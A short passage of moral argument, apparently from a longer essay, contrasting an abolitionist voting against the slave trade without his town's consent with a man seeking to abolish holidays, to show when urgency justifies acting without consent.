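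Waiting for consent can also harm people, and they may not be the ones whose consent is missing. British ships took more than a million and a half people from Africa between 1750 and Parliament's ban in 1807. If the abolitionist's vote could have ended the trade sooner, he would have had a strong reason to cast it without the town's permission. The man who wants to abolish holidays has no comparable reason to hurry, because nobody is harmed while he tries to persuade the town.
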